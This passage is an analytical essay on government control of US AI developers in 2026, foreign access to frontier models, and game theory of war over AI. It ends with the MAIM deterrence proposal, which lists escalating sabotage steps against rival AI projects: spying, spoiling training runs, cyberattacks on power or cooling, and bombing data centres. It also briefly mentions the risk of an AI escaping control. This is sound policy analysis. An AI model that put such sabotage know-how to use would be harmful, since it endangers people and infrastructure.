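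| Compulsory orders | Service on the government's terms | The company and payment for its work | The threat to use the Defense Production Act |
| Equity stake | Part of the profits and perhaps some votes | The rest of the shares | OpenAI's reported offer |
| Nationalisation | Ownership and control | Compensation | No American AI developer so far |

The methods further down the table interfere more with ownership, but they do not always cost a company more. The June order did not affect Anthropic's ownership, but it took the company's two best products off the market. An order to serve the military could have let Anthropic keep all its other customers.

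*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains what Hegseth's other threat could have meant. The act, which at the time ran until September 2026, lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, and the government regularly does this. The act also lets him require companies to accept contracts, and it lets him decide how they distribute goods and services. Governments have barely used the distribution power since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it.

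The legal question would have been whether Claude without the two restrictions was the same product. The government could have argued that the model was identical and only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were part of the service and that it offered nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the act's breadth slightly favours the government.

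Removing the restrictions from the contract might not have been enough, because training can also make a model refuse some requests. An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, since the government would be asking for something closer to a new product. It might also have violated Anthropic's freedom of speech, if courts regard training as expression. But refusing an order under the act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to intervene. Rozenshtein points out that the threat alone may change a company's behaviour.

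### Equity stakes

OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a 5 per cent stake, and President Trump has said he considered a stake in Nvidia. A 5 per cent stake is too small to change the government's incentives much. If a government order cost OpenAI $100, the government would lose only $5 as a shareholder.

The stake would also add little to what the government gets from a profitable developer through taxes. The federal tax on company profits is 21 per cent, so from a profit of 100 the government would take 21 in tax and own about 4 of the remaining 79, for a total of about 25. In the earlier example of a seized AI developer, a share above about 15 per cent made seizure a bad bargain, and the tax alone would exceed that level. The stake matters more while a developer is making losses and owes no profit tax, because the government would still hold shares whose value a seizure could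 destroy.

Owning part of one developer could also distort how the government treats the others. If it owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, an order that drove customers from Anthropic to OpenAI would raise the value of the government's shares. The government could avoid this conflict by holding similar stakes in every leading developer, but then it would profit from high prices across the industry.

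### Could the government take control at a discount?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. Courts generally base this on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, and the market price is the natural starting point for freely traded shares. At the price Anthropic hoped for in its public listing, buying the whole company would cost about $1.4 trillion.

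Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government might pay much less by taking only the shares that carry control. His first example is a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each and one vote per share. Taking them all would cost $200 million, while 51 per cent would cost $102 million and still let the government choose the board.

Anthropic separates control from ownership much further. Under its listing documents, a trust will hold one share that lets it appoint most of the board, and a company owned by the founders will hold another with 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters. Neither share carries any claim to the company's economic value, so the government could take both and leave the valuable shares with their owners.

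Porcaro expects courts to put some price on control, though perhaps far below $1.4 trillion. The other shareholders might have a weak claim because they still own their shares and had agreed to let others run the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and it warns in its listing documents that the trust may act against shareholders' interests.

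However, investors who accepted the risk that Anthropic's trustees would put its mission first did not necessarily accept the risk that the government would choose its directors. Porcaro himself thinks shareholders would have a better case if the government shut the company down than if it kept running the business much as before. The discount is therefore easiest to defend when the government changes little about the business.

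That limits the plan but does not make it useless. If the government stopped all commercial sales so that Anthropic could work only for the military, the shareholders would lose most of their investment and could demand a great deal. Dropping the two restrictions from military contracts, however, might hardly affect profits. The cheap route would therefore suit a dispute like February's better than it would suit a full conversion to military work.

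Comparing the purchase prices also overstates the saving, because the control shares bring no profits. Suppose the company is worth $1,400 billion, a takeover destroys 30 per cent of that value, and a court prices control at $280 billion. All these figures except the target valuation are invented.

| Billions of dollars | Government takes everything | Government takes control only |
|---|---|---|
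| Compensation | 1,400 | 280 |
| Value of the company the government then owns | 980 | 0 |
| Government's net cost | 420 | 280 |
| Loss to the remaining shareholders | 0 | 420 |

The compensation falls by $1.12 trillion, but the government's net cost falls by only $140 billion. If the government takes only control, shareholders bear the $420 billion of damage instead of taxpayers. The lower compensation could still be decisive for a government that can raise $280 billion but not $1.4 trillion.

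The shares may also lose their power in the government's hands. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. If that rule survived a seizure, the government might have to use the founders' votes quickly. The trust's share would still let the government appoint most of the directors, but those directors would have legal duties to the company and could expect lawsuits.

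The president would also need legal authority to seize, which the duty to pay compensation does not give him. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and Porcaro expects shareholders to make the same argument. He concedes that taking two controlling shares would be novel, that courts might be sceptical, and that engineers could leave. The evidence on oil and mining seizures gives good reason to worry about engineers leaving.

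Porcaro shows that concentrated control can make a company easier to take over. This applies to other developers too; he notes that a nonprofit controls OpenAI and appoints its whole board while holding only 26 per cent of its stock. But it is less clear why a government would take over a company when it can get so much through licences. In June Washington obtained early access, computing power and changes to Anthropic's safeguards without buying any shares. It would need control mainly for things the managers refused to do even under an order, such as changing how they train a model, and staff are most likely to resign over those same things.

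### State control and private control

Hegseth and the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argue that only accountable officials should decide how the country fights. A supplier that can withhold or alter an essential technology may put an operation at risk even if it means no harm. If the military comes to depend on a few AI models, their developers' terms could limit what an elected government can do.

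A government can keep control of military decisions without controlling its suppliers, because it can buy from someone else. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The reply that the government can buy elsewhere is convincing while several companies offer similar models. It would be much weaker if one developer were far ahead, since that developer's refusal to sell could leave the military with nothing as good.

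Another argument for state control rests on the developers' own warnings. If an AI model could help someone attack hospitals or make a biological weapon, people who never bought it would bear much of the harm, while the developer would keep the profit. Porcaro suggests that a government might eventually believe companies that say they shouldn't be trusted with such power alone. State ownership would let the government slow or stop a project even if shareholders wanted to continue.

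But regulation could do the same, and Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. A state that owned the developer would also want the technology for its military, so it would have reasons to accept risks. It would be inspecting its own project, and officials who found a danger would have to report it to the government that wanted the model.

Supporters of private control value a company's ability to refuse the government. Amodei argues that some surveillance is legal only because the law has not kept up with AI, so a promise to use a model lawfully gives Americans little protection. A private company can say this publicly and sue, as Anthropic did. An official running a state laboratory could resign but could not sue the government over contract terms.

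A company's refusal does little as a safeguard if a competitor agrees. Anthropic's restrictions would have protected Americans from mass surveillance with Claude, but not with another model. A company can also refuse for bad reasons, and voters cannot remove its executives. The supply-risk label makes refusal more expensive. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling exposed American firms to punishment for turning down the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

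Private control may also produce better models. Researchers can move between competing laboratories, and investors pay for work that might fail. Kahn reports that after the June order Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home. A takeover could drive away more researchers. But losing them matters less to a government that mainly wants a finished model for military use.

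Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to the Pentagon or its suppliers. A law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would bind every developer, so the Pentagon could not avoid a restriction by switching suppliers. A developer that accepted "any lawful use" would also know what it was agreeing to.

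## Foreign governments seeking access to American frontier models in 2026

People outside the United States regained access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, but Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a limited number of approved partners. Foreign governments wanted Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers exploited them. Over the next five months, allied governments found that their access depended on the US government at least as much as on the developers.

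### Who got what, and when

A few days after the June order, Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked at the G7 summit in Évian, France, for an exemption that would let British citizens and companies use both models. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced* (2026), an article in the partisan American outlet Human Events, describes the request, relaying a report from the *New York Post*. An unnamed American official told the *Post* that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because the order was meant to protect American technology. The refusal also covered the other G7 allies, including Canada and Japan.

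That account rests largely on one anonymous official, but later events fit it. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the same day (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Exempting Britain would also have been hard, since Anthropic had no quick way to identify its British users.

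Until July, Anthropic chose the early users of Mythos itself, through an initiative called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that both lists of partners now needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

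Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can be free to refuse a request and still expect to suffer for refusing, and Anthropic had just lost its two best products for more than two weeks. Other American measures that year were voluntary in the same sense. In August the administration settled the details of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced models can hack, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed voluntary safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

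| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | G7 allies | US official rules out an exemption |
| 26 June | More than 100 US organisations | Regain Mythos 5 |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency | Confirms it is testing Mythos 5 |
| September | US organisations only | Receive Mythos 5.1 |
| 11 October | Britain's AI Security Institute | US reportedly drops its objection to early testing |
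| 30 November | US public-sector security teams | Can use Mythos 5.2 |

The EU got access to Mythos three months after Anthropic had released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). A European Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and said that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). So the delay hurt the EU less than it would have if Anthropic had been the only supplier.

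American agencies continued to get newer versions than the allies had been offered. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), the source for the last row of the table, announced that verified teams could use Mythos 5.2 on a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for American government work.

### Britain's testers wait their turn

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities and the risk of misuse. The leading American developers had voluntarily let it examine their models before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report summarised in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK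 AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

A senior American official said the government wanted US systems secured before developers shared the models with partners. The official also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had by then withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The company said it was working with the government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible.

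President Trump had met Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, at the United Nations two days before the Politico report, but close relations with Washington did not protect Britain's access. The request also shows that a foreign government gains little from a developer's goodwill alone. The companies wanted to keep their arrangement with the institute, but another government could suspend it by asking.

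On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had soon reversed the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister confirmed that the country would keep its early access, Japan Today reported in *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

Neither account explains the change of mind. One possible reason is that the institute's work is useful to the United States, since a second team of experienced testers, paid for by Britain, may find dangers that the American agencies miss. If the institute only needed a model for a short test, Washington could also get most of what it wanted by testing first instead of keeping the British out. The October reports don't make clear whether American agencies would still go first.

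### Who heard first about the cryptographic weaknesses

Besides access to a model, an ally may want to know what a developer has found with models that nobody outside the company can use. In December, both companies had such findings to share.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not say when they made the discoveries, so readers cannot tell how long the US government knew before anyone else did.

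Britain learned of the discovery from the United States rather than from the companies. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that his agency had heard about it through classified channels. He said the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, but that there was no immediate threat. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA", the American signals intelligence agency.

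The NSA had published its own warning the day before. The order was therefore the companies first, then the US government, then at least one close ally, and then everyone else. The companies' joint statement mentions no other government.

A state near the end of that order has reason to worry even if every state before it is friendly. Whitehouse expected exploiting the weaknesses to remain "the domain of national security", which means intelligence agencies might be able to do it. An agency that knows about a weakness can protect its own government's messages and read other people's until they switch to safer methods. Nothing in the public record suggests that the United States used the discovery this way. But an ally that learns about such a weakness late can't rule this out, and has no model of its own to check with.

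Disclosure also removes some of that advantage, because everyone then knows to switch. The two companies and the US government urged a faster move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said it was critical that the developers act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". Companies had made that promise voluntarily in September, and by December a senior official could publicly hold them to it.

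### What a delay costs an ally

How much a three-month wait matters depends on when a hostile state or a criminal group will have an equally good model, though the wait may sound short to a government that usually takes years to buy a computer system.

In an invented example, attackers will have such a model in 24 weeks, and a government with access can find and repair five serious weaknesses a week. A government that gets access today repairs 120 before the attackers have the model, while one that waits 12 weeks repairs 60.

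| Attackers catch up after | Repairs with access today | Repairs after a 12-week wait |
|---|---|---|
| 36 weeks | 180 | 120 |
| 24 weeks | 120 | 60 |
| 12 weeks | 60 | 0 |

In every row of the table, waiting means the government makes 60 fewer repairs. But if it repairs the worst weaknesses first, losing the first 60 repairs does far more damage than losing the last 60. Fast imitation by rivals therefore makes early access more urgent for defence, even though it makes that access less valuable to a business that could wait for a cheaper model.

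Getting a model first gives the home state a strong bargaining position. It can ask an ally for something in return for receiving the model weeks earlier, rather than for receiving it at all, and it gives up little because it has already had the weeks it needed. It may also have a good reason to go first, because if many American and foreign organisations receive a model at once, one of them is more likely to leak a weakness before anyone has repaired it.

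### What allies can offer or threaten

Britain's main offer is its testing expertise, but testers stay expert only by testing new models. If Washington shut the institute out for a few years, its staff would fall behind or leave, and Britain would have less to offer in return for renewed access. Britain was therefore in a better bargaining position in October, soon after the restriction began, than it would have been after a long restriction.

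The Gulf states can offer land, energy and money for data centres. The UAE gained access mainly by making concessions to Washington, rather than by paying more for a model. Iran's attacks have since made sites in the region less attractive.

Nobody can produce the most advanced chips without machines from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most precise lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In theory, the Dutch government could refuse to export them until its citizens got equal access to American AI. An export ban would take time to hurt, because factories would keep running the machines they already have. Stopping repairs and spare parts would hurt sooner. Either step would damage ASML, its customers in Taiwan and South Korea, and the supply of chips to Europe, so Washington might reasonably doubt that the Dutch would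 do it. The machines are more useful to the Netherlands as a reason for Washington to treat it well than as a threat.

The European Union has a large market and the power to regulate it. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers might get the EU access to a model without paying, but they apply only to models that a developer offers in the EU. If Washington stops a developer from offering Mythos there, the Commission cannot demand access to it, and threatening to close the market would put no pressure on a developer already barred from selling there.

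The EU could still threaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's European sales of models they are free to export. But the US government decides which models they may export, so the threat would work only if the companies could persuade Washington to allow the export, or if Washington cared about their European income. Threats against a developer are most useful for getting things the developer controls, such as local data storage or a lower price.

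An ally can also offer to follow American security rules and let American officials inspect its computers. If Washington's main fear is that a model will leak, this removes part of the objection. It does less damage than a chip embargo and creates no enemies, but it gives the United States more control over the ally's systems, which is part of what some allies are trying to avoid.

### Japan looks for alternatives as well as access

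*Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that Japanese banks formed partnerships with Google and Anthropic to use frontier models against cyberattacks. After a surge in attacks, the Japanese government also planned to seek early access to information about software weaknesses from American AI companies, according to the headline of iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from US AI*. This information would let Japan repair some of its software without having the model that found the flaws, and Washington might share it more readily than the model itself.

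Meanwhile Tokyo pitched Japanese AI to India, Malaysia and other countries because it feared that a foreign government might cut off access to software, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026). The article presents India and Malaysia as possible customers or partners of Japan, rather than as fellow members of a buyers' bloc for American models.

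A Japanese alternative would still help every country that could use it, even if none did, because having a fallback would improve the terms they could get from American suppliers. Each country would therefore like another to pay for developing it. Japan can recover some of its costs from customers, but it can't charge a country that mentions the Japanese model in talks with Washington and then buys an American one.

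The other governments also negotiated separately. Starmer asked for an exemption for the British, the Commission dealt with Anthropic over ENISA, and Abu Dhabi made its own agreement with Washington. Their interests differ, as the oil companies' did in 1971, which makes it hard for them to stay together as a bloc. Britain learned about the cryptographic weaknesses through an intelligence relationship that most EU countries do not have, and it would risk that relationship if it joined them in refusing American terms.

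### What limits the price of access

As with Nvidia's chips, the price depends on the buyer's next best alternative. In an invented example, the best American model is worth 50 a year to a foreign government, and a second American developer's model is worth 47. A Chinese open-weight model is worth 35, but running it would cost the government 5, leaving 30. For simplicity, the American developers have no costs.

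If both American developers are free to sell, the second would accept almost any price, so the first can charge only about 3, the difference in quality between their models. If the US government decides who may buy from either of them, the foreign government can't use one developer's offer to bargain down the other's price, and its alternative is the Chinese model. It would then give as much as 20 for permission to buy.

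| Situation | Most the foreign government will give |
|---|---|
| American developers compete freely | 3 |
| Washington decides who may buy from either | 20 |
| The same, but the Chinese model improves by 7 | 13 |
| The same, but no Chinese model exists | 50 |

Government approval therefore turns competing American companies into something close to a single seller. The companies may not gain from this. If they still compete for approved customers, their prices stay low and Washington can collect most of the 20 as diplomatic or commercial concessions. A developer that complains about the approval process may be losing customers while its government gets the benefit.

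The third and fourth rows show how much depends on China. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best American ones, though the gap may be smaller on some tasks. Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in finding the flaws behind the June export order, but that was a narrow test. A foreign government that mainly needs to check its software for common flaws may find a cheaper model good enough.

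Other suppliers took advantage of the June shutdown. Before the US government lifted the controls, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models that they presented as alternatives to Mythos and Fable (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). For later negotiations, the speed of the companies' response matters more than the quality of their models. A long American ban would give such companies more customers and more money to improve their models.

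Open weights also appeal to a government that fears losing access, because nobody can take them back. However, the government may not trust a Chinese model with military secrets, or may worry about hidden flaws. Running the model on its own computers stops the model from sending data to China, but doesn't reveal any flaws introduced in training. An intelligence agency might value the Chinese model at 10 instead of 35, and would then pay much more for the American one.

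Copying and theft limit the price for some states more than others. An ally caught stealing the weights, or breaking the developer's rules by training its own model on an American model's answers, could lose the access it already has, so theft is a poor substitute for buying as long as the price is moderate. A hostile state that cannot buy at any price has no access to lose. Theft replaces a purchase for that state, and the developer earns nothing from it whether or not it steals.

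### China's controls on its own models

China can also use export licensing to stop its companies from supplying foreigners. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, the Chinese commerce ministry added technology for personalised recommendations to the list of exports that need a licence. This gave Beijing a veto over any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

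China's main rules for generative AI, the interim measures that took effect in August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in China. Before offering a service that could influence public opinion, a company must assess its security and register its algorithms. The measures give the state a check on what Chinese people can ask a model, but leave companies much freer to publish the model's weights for users elsewhere.

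Publishing model weights openly has served China's interests while its best models have trailed American ones. Beijing does not give up much military advantage, since a rival with better American models gains little from a Chinese one. Open publication also attracts foreign users and reduces what American companies and their government can demand in return for access. These reasons would weaken if a Chinese company took the lead. Publishing its weights would then help the United States, and Beijing would have the same motive to withhold them as Washington had with Mythos.

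Beijing can't withdraw a Chinese model that thousands of people have downloaded, but it can stop the company from publishing the next one. Foreign governments that rely on Chinese models therefore have an alternative to American ones only as long as the models they've downloaded stay useful, which could be less than a year. A government that wants a lasting alternative needs people who can improve an open model themselves, and the computers to do it.

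### Why a state might attack instead of paying

So far, the worst outcome for a foreign state seeking access has been a high price or a long wait. But a state that expects to fall behind permanently might consider sabotaging a rival's AI projects or attacking the rival's data centres.

War is puzzling at first, because it destroys things that both sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that if two states agree on who would probably win, some division of the stakes gives each of them more than it would expect to get by fighting, since fighting harms both. One obstacle to agreeing on that division is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to exaggerate or hide them. Another is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement after it becomes stronger.

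Robert Powell developed the second explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He showed that the size and speed of the change are what matter. A rising state can pay a declining one to stay peaceful, but it can give only a limited amount in any one period. If the declining state's position is about to get much worse, even the largest payment the rising state can make now won't make up for the loss, and the declining state can't believe promises of later payments.

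This invented example uses the same discount factor as the Iranian one, 0.9. States A and B divide benefits such as trade, territory and influence, which are worth 1 a year and so 10 in total. By attacking now, B could secure half of them for ever but would lose 1.5 in the fighting, so an attack is worth 3.5 to it. A is close to building a much better AI, which would reduce what B could win by fighting next year. A can give B at most all of this year's benefits. From next year on, B can count only on what it could then get by fighting, because A has no reason to give it more.

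| Share B could win by fighting next year | Most that waiting can be worth to B | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.7 | Accept a payment |
| 40% | 3.25 | Attack |
| 10% | 1 | Attack |

The figure in the first row is this year's 1 plus 0.9 × (4.5 − 1.5). B attacks if it expects its share to fall below about 43 per cent. In the last row, B would lose more than it could win by attacking next year, so it expects nothing after this year.

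Suppose the fall from 50 to 10 per cent takes eight years instead of one, at five points a year. A can then keep the peace by giving B 0.8 in the first year, 0.75 in the second and slightly less in each later year. The total decline is the same, but B never loses so much in any one year that A can't make up for the loss.

In the sudden case, A would gladly promise to be generous later, because an attack would hurt A too. But both know A could break the promise. Giving B access to the AI might prevent an attack, because it would keep B from becoming so weak. If A handed over enough technology to keep B's share at 45 per cent, B would have no reason to attack.

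Network access would not reassure B, because A could switch it off in a crisis. B would want the weights and enough computers to run them, but A might refuse to hand these over, since the aim of many AI projects is to get ahead. A private developer willing to sell to B at a good price could in principle prevent a war, but its home state's export controls could block the sale.

The example may also overstate the appeal of attacking, because it assumes that one attack settles the matter permanently. If A could rebuild, so that the attack kept B's half share for only five years, attacking would be worth about 0.5, and B would accept A's payment of 1 instead. This version is probably closer to the truth, because the researchers and their knowledge would survive a strike on a data centre. If retaliation raised the cost of attacking from 1.5 to 5, an attack would be worth nothing even if its effects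 lasted.

Fearon's other obstacle, private information, makes the danger harder to judge because B cannot see exactly how far A's developers have got. Developers who need investors have reason to exaggerate their progress, while their government may want to hide it. B might attack to stop a breakthrough that was years away, or do nothing because it had heard too many false alarms.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

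*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. It argues that no great power would tolerate a rival's attempt to gain lasting control through AI, because the rival might dominate everyone else or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project, and each state, knowing this, would hesitate to start one.

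They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They described a series of steps that a worried state could take, each more serious than the last:

1. Spy on the rival's projects.
2. Use hackers or insiders to spoil training runs secretly.
3. Attack power supplies or cooling systems openly by computer.
4. Bomb the data centres.

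They thought that this situation already existed to some extent, because large data centres are hard to hide and defend. To make it more stable, they recommended that states tell one another how they would respond, so that a small act of sabotage does not look like the start of a war. They also recommended building large data centres far from cities. States could agree on inspections too, so that they would not have to guess what their rivals were doing.

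Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that B can delay A's project by sabotage. B then keeps its half of the benefits, minus 0.1 a year for the sabotage. If the sabotage always works, B gets 0.4 a year, worth 4 in total. That is better than the 3.5 from an open attack, so reliable sabotage could replace a war. But if sabotage fails one year in ten, and B loses everything from the year after a failure, it is worth only 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 2.1. B prefers sabotage to attacking only if it works more than 98 per cent of the time.

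Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be nearly as reliable as nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, questioned the comparison in 2025. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and the threat works because neither side can destroy all of the other's weapons. A state that relies on sabotage must strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, and be confident that the strike will work. A government could protect its project by spreading it over many sites, keeping copies of the weights, or moving it underground, as the UAE was considering for some of its data centres.

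Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, focused on what states can observe. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better algorithm. Of two data centres that look alike and use the same amount of power, one might be running a shopping assistant and the other a system that designs its own successor. A state could therefore strike too early, on a false alarm, or too late.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect information. AI companies have thousands of employees and have kept secrets poorly, so a capable intelligence service should learn of a decisive project in time. A state also does not have to be certain of success. If it has a fair chance of ruining an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, its rival may prefer to negotiate.

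The reply is better at discouraging an open bid for dominance than at preventing gradual progress. A government can tell its rival not to start a project whose stated purpose is to take control of the world, but it would find it much harder to object to a company that releases a slightly better model every two months and earns most of its money from programmers. No single release would justify an act of war, but together they could shift the balance of power. If the shift is slow enough, the rising state could keep the peace by compensating its rivals along the way, as in the eight-year example. The situation becomes dangerous if ordinary progress suddenly accelerates, perhaps because AI has begun to do most of the research, and rivals have little time to strike a deal or check what they have heard.

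The threat of attack also weakens the developer's bargaining position with its home state. A company can hire guards and improve its computer security, but it can't defend a data centre against missiles or retaliate against a foreign intelligence service. As rival states grow more fearful of its work, the developer needs its home state's protection more and is less able to refuse that state's terms.
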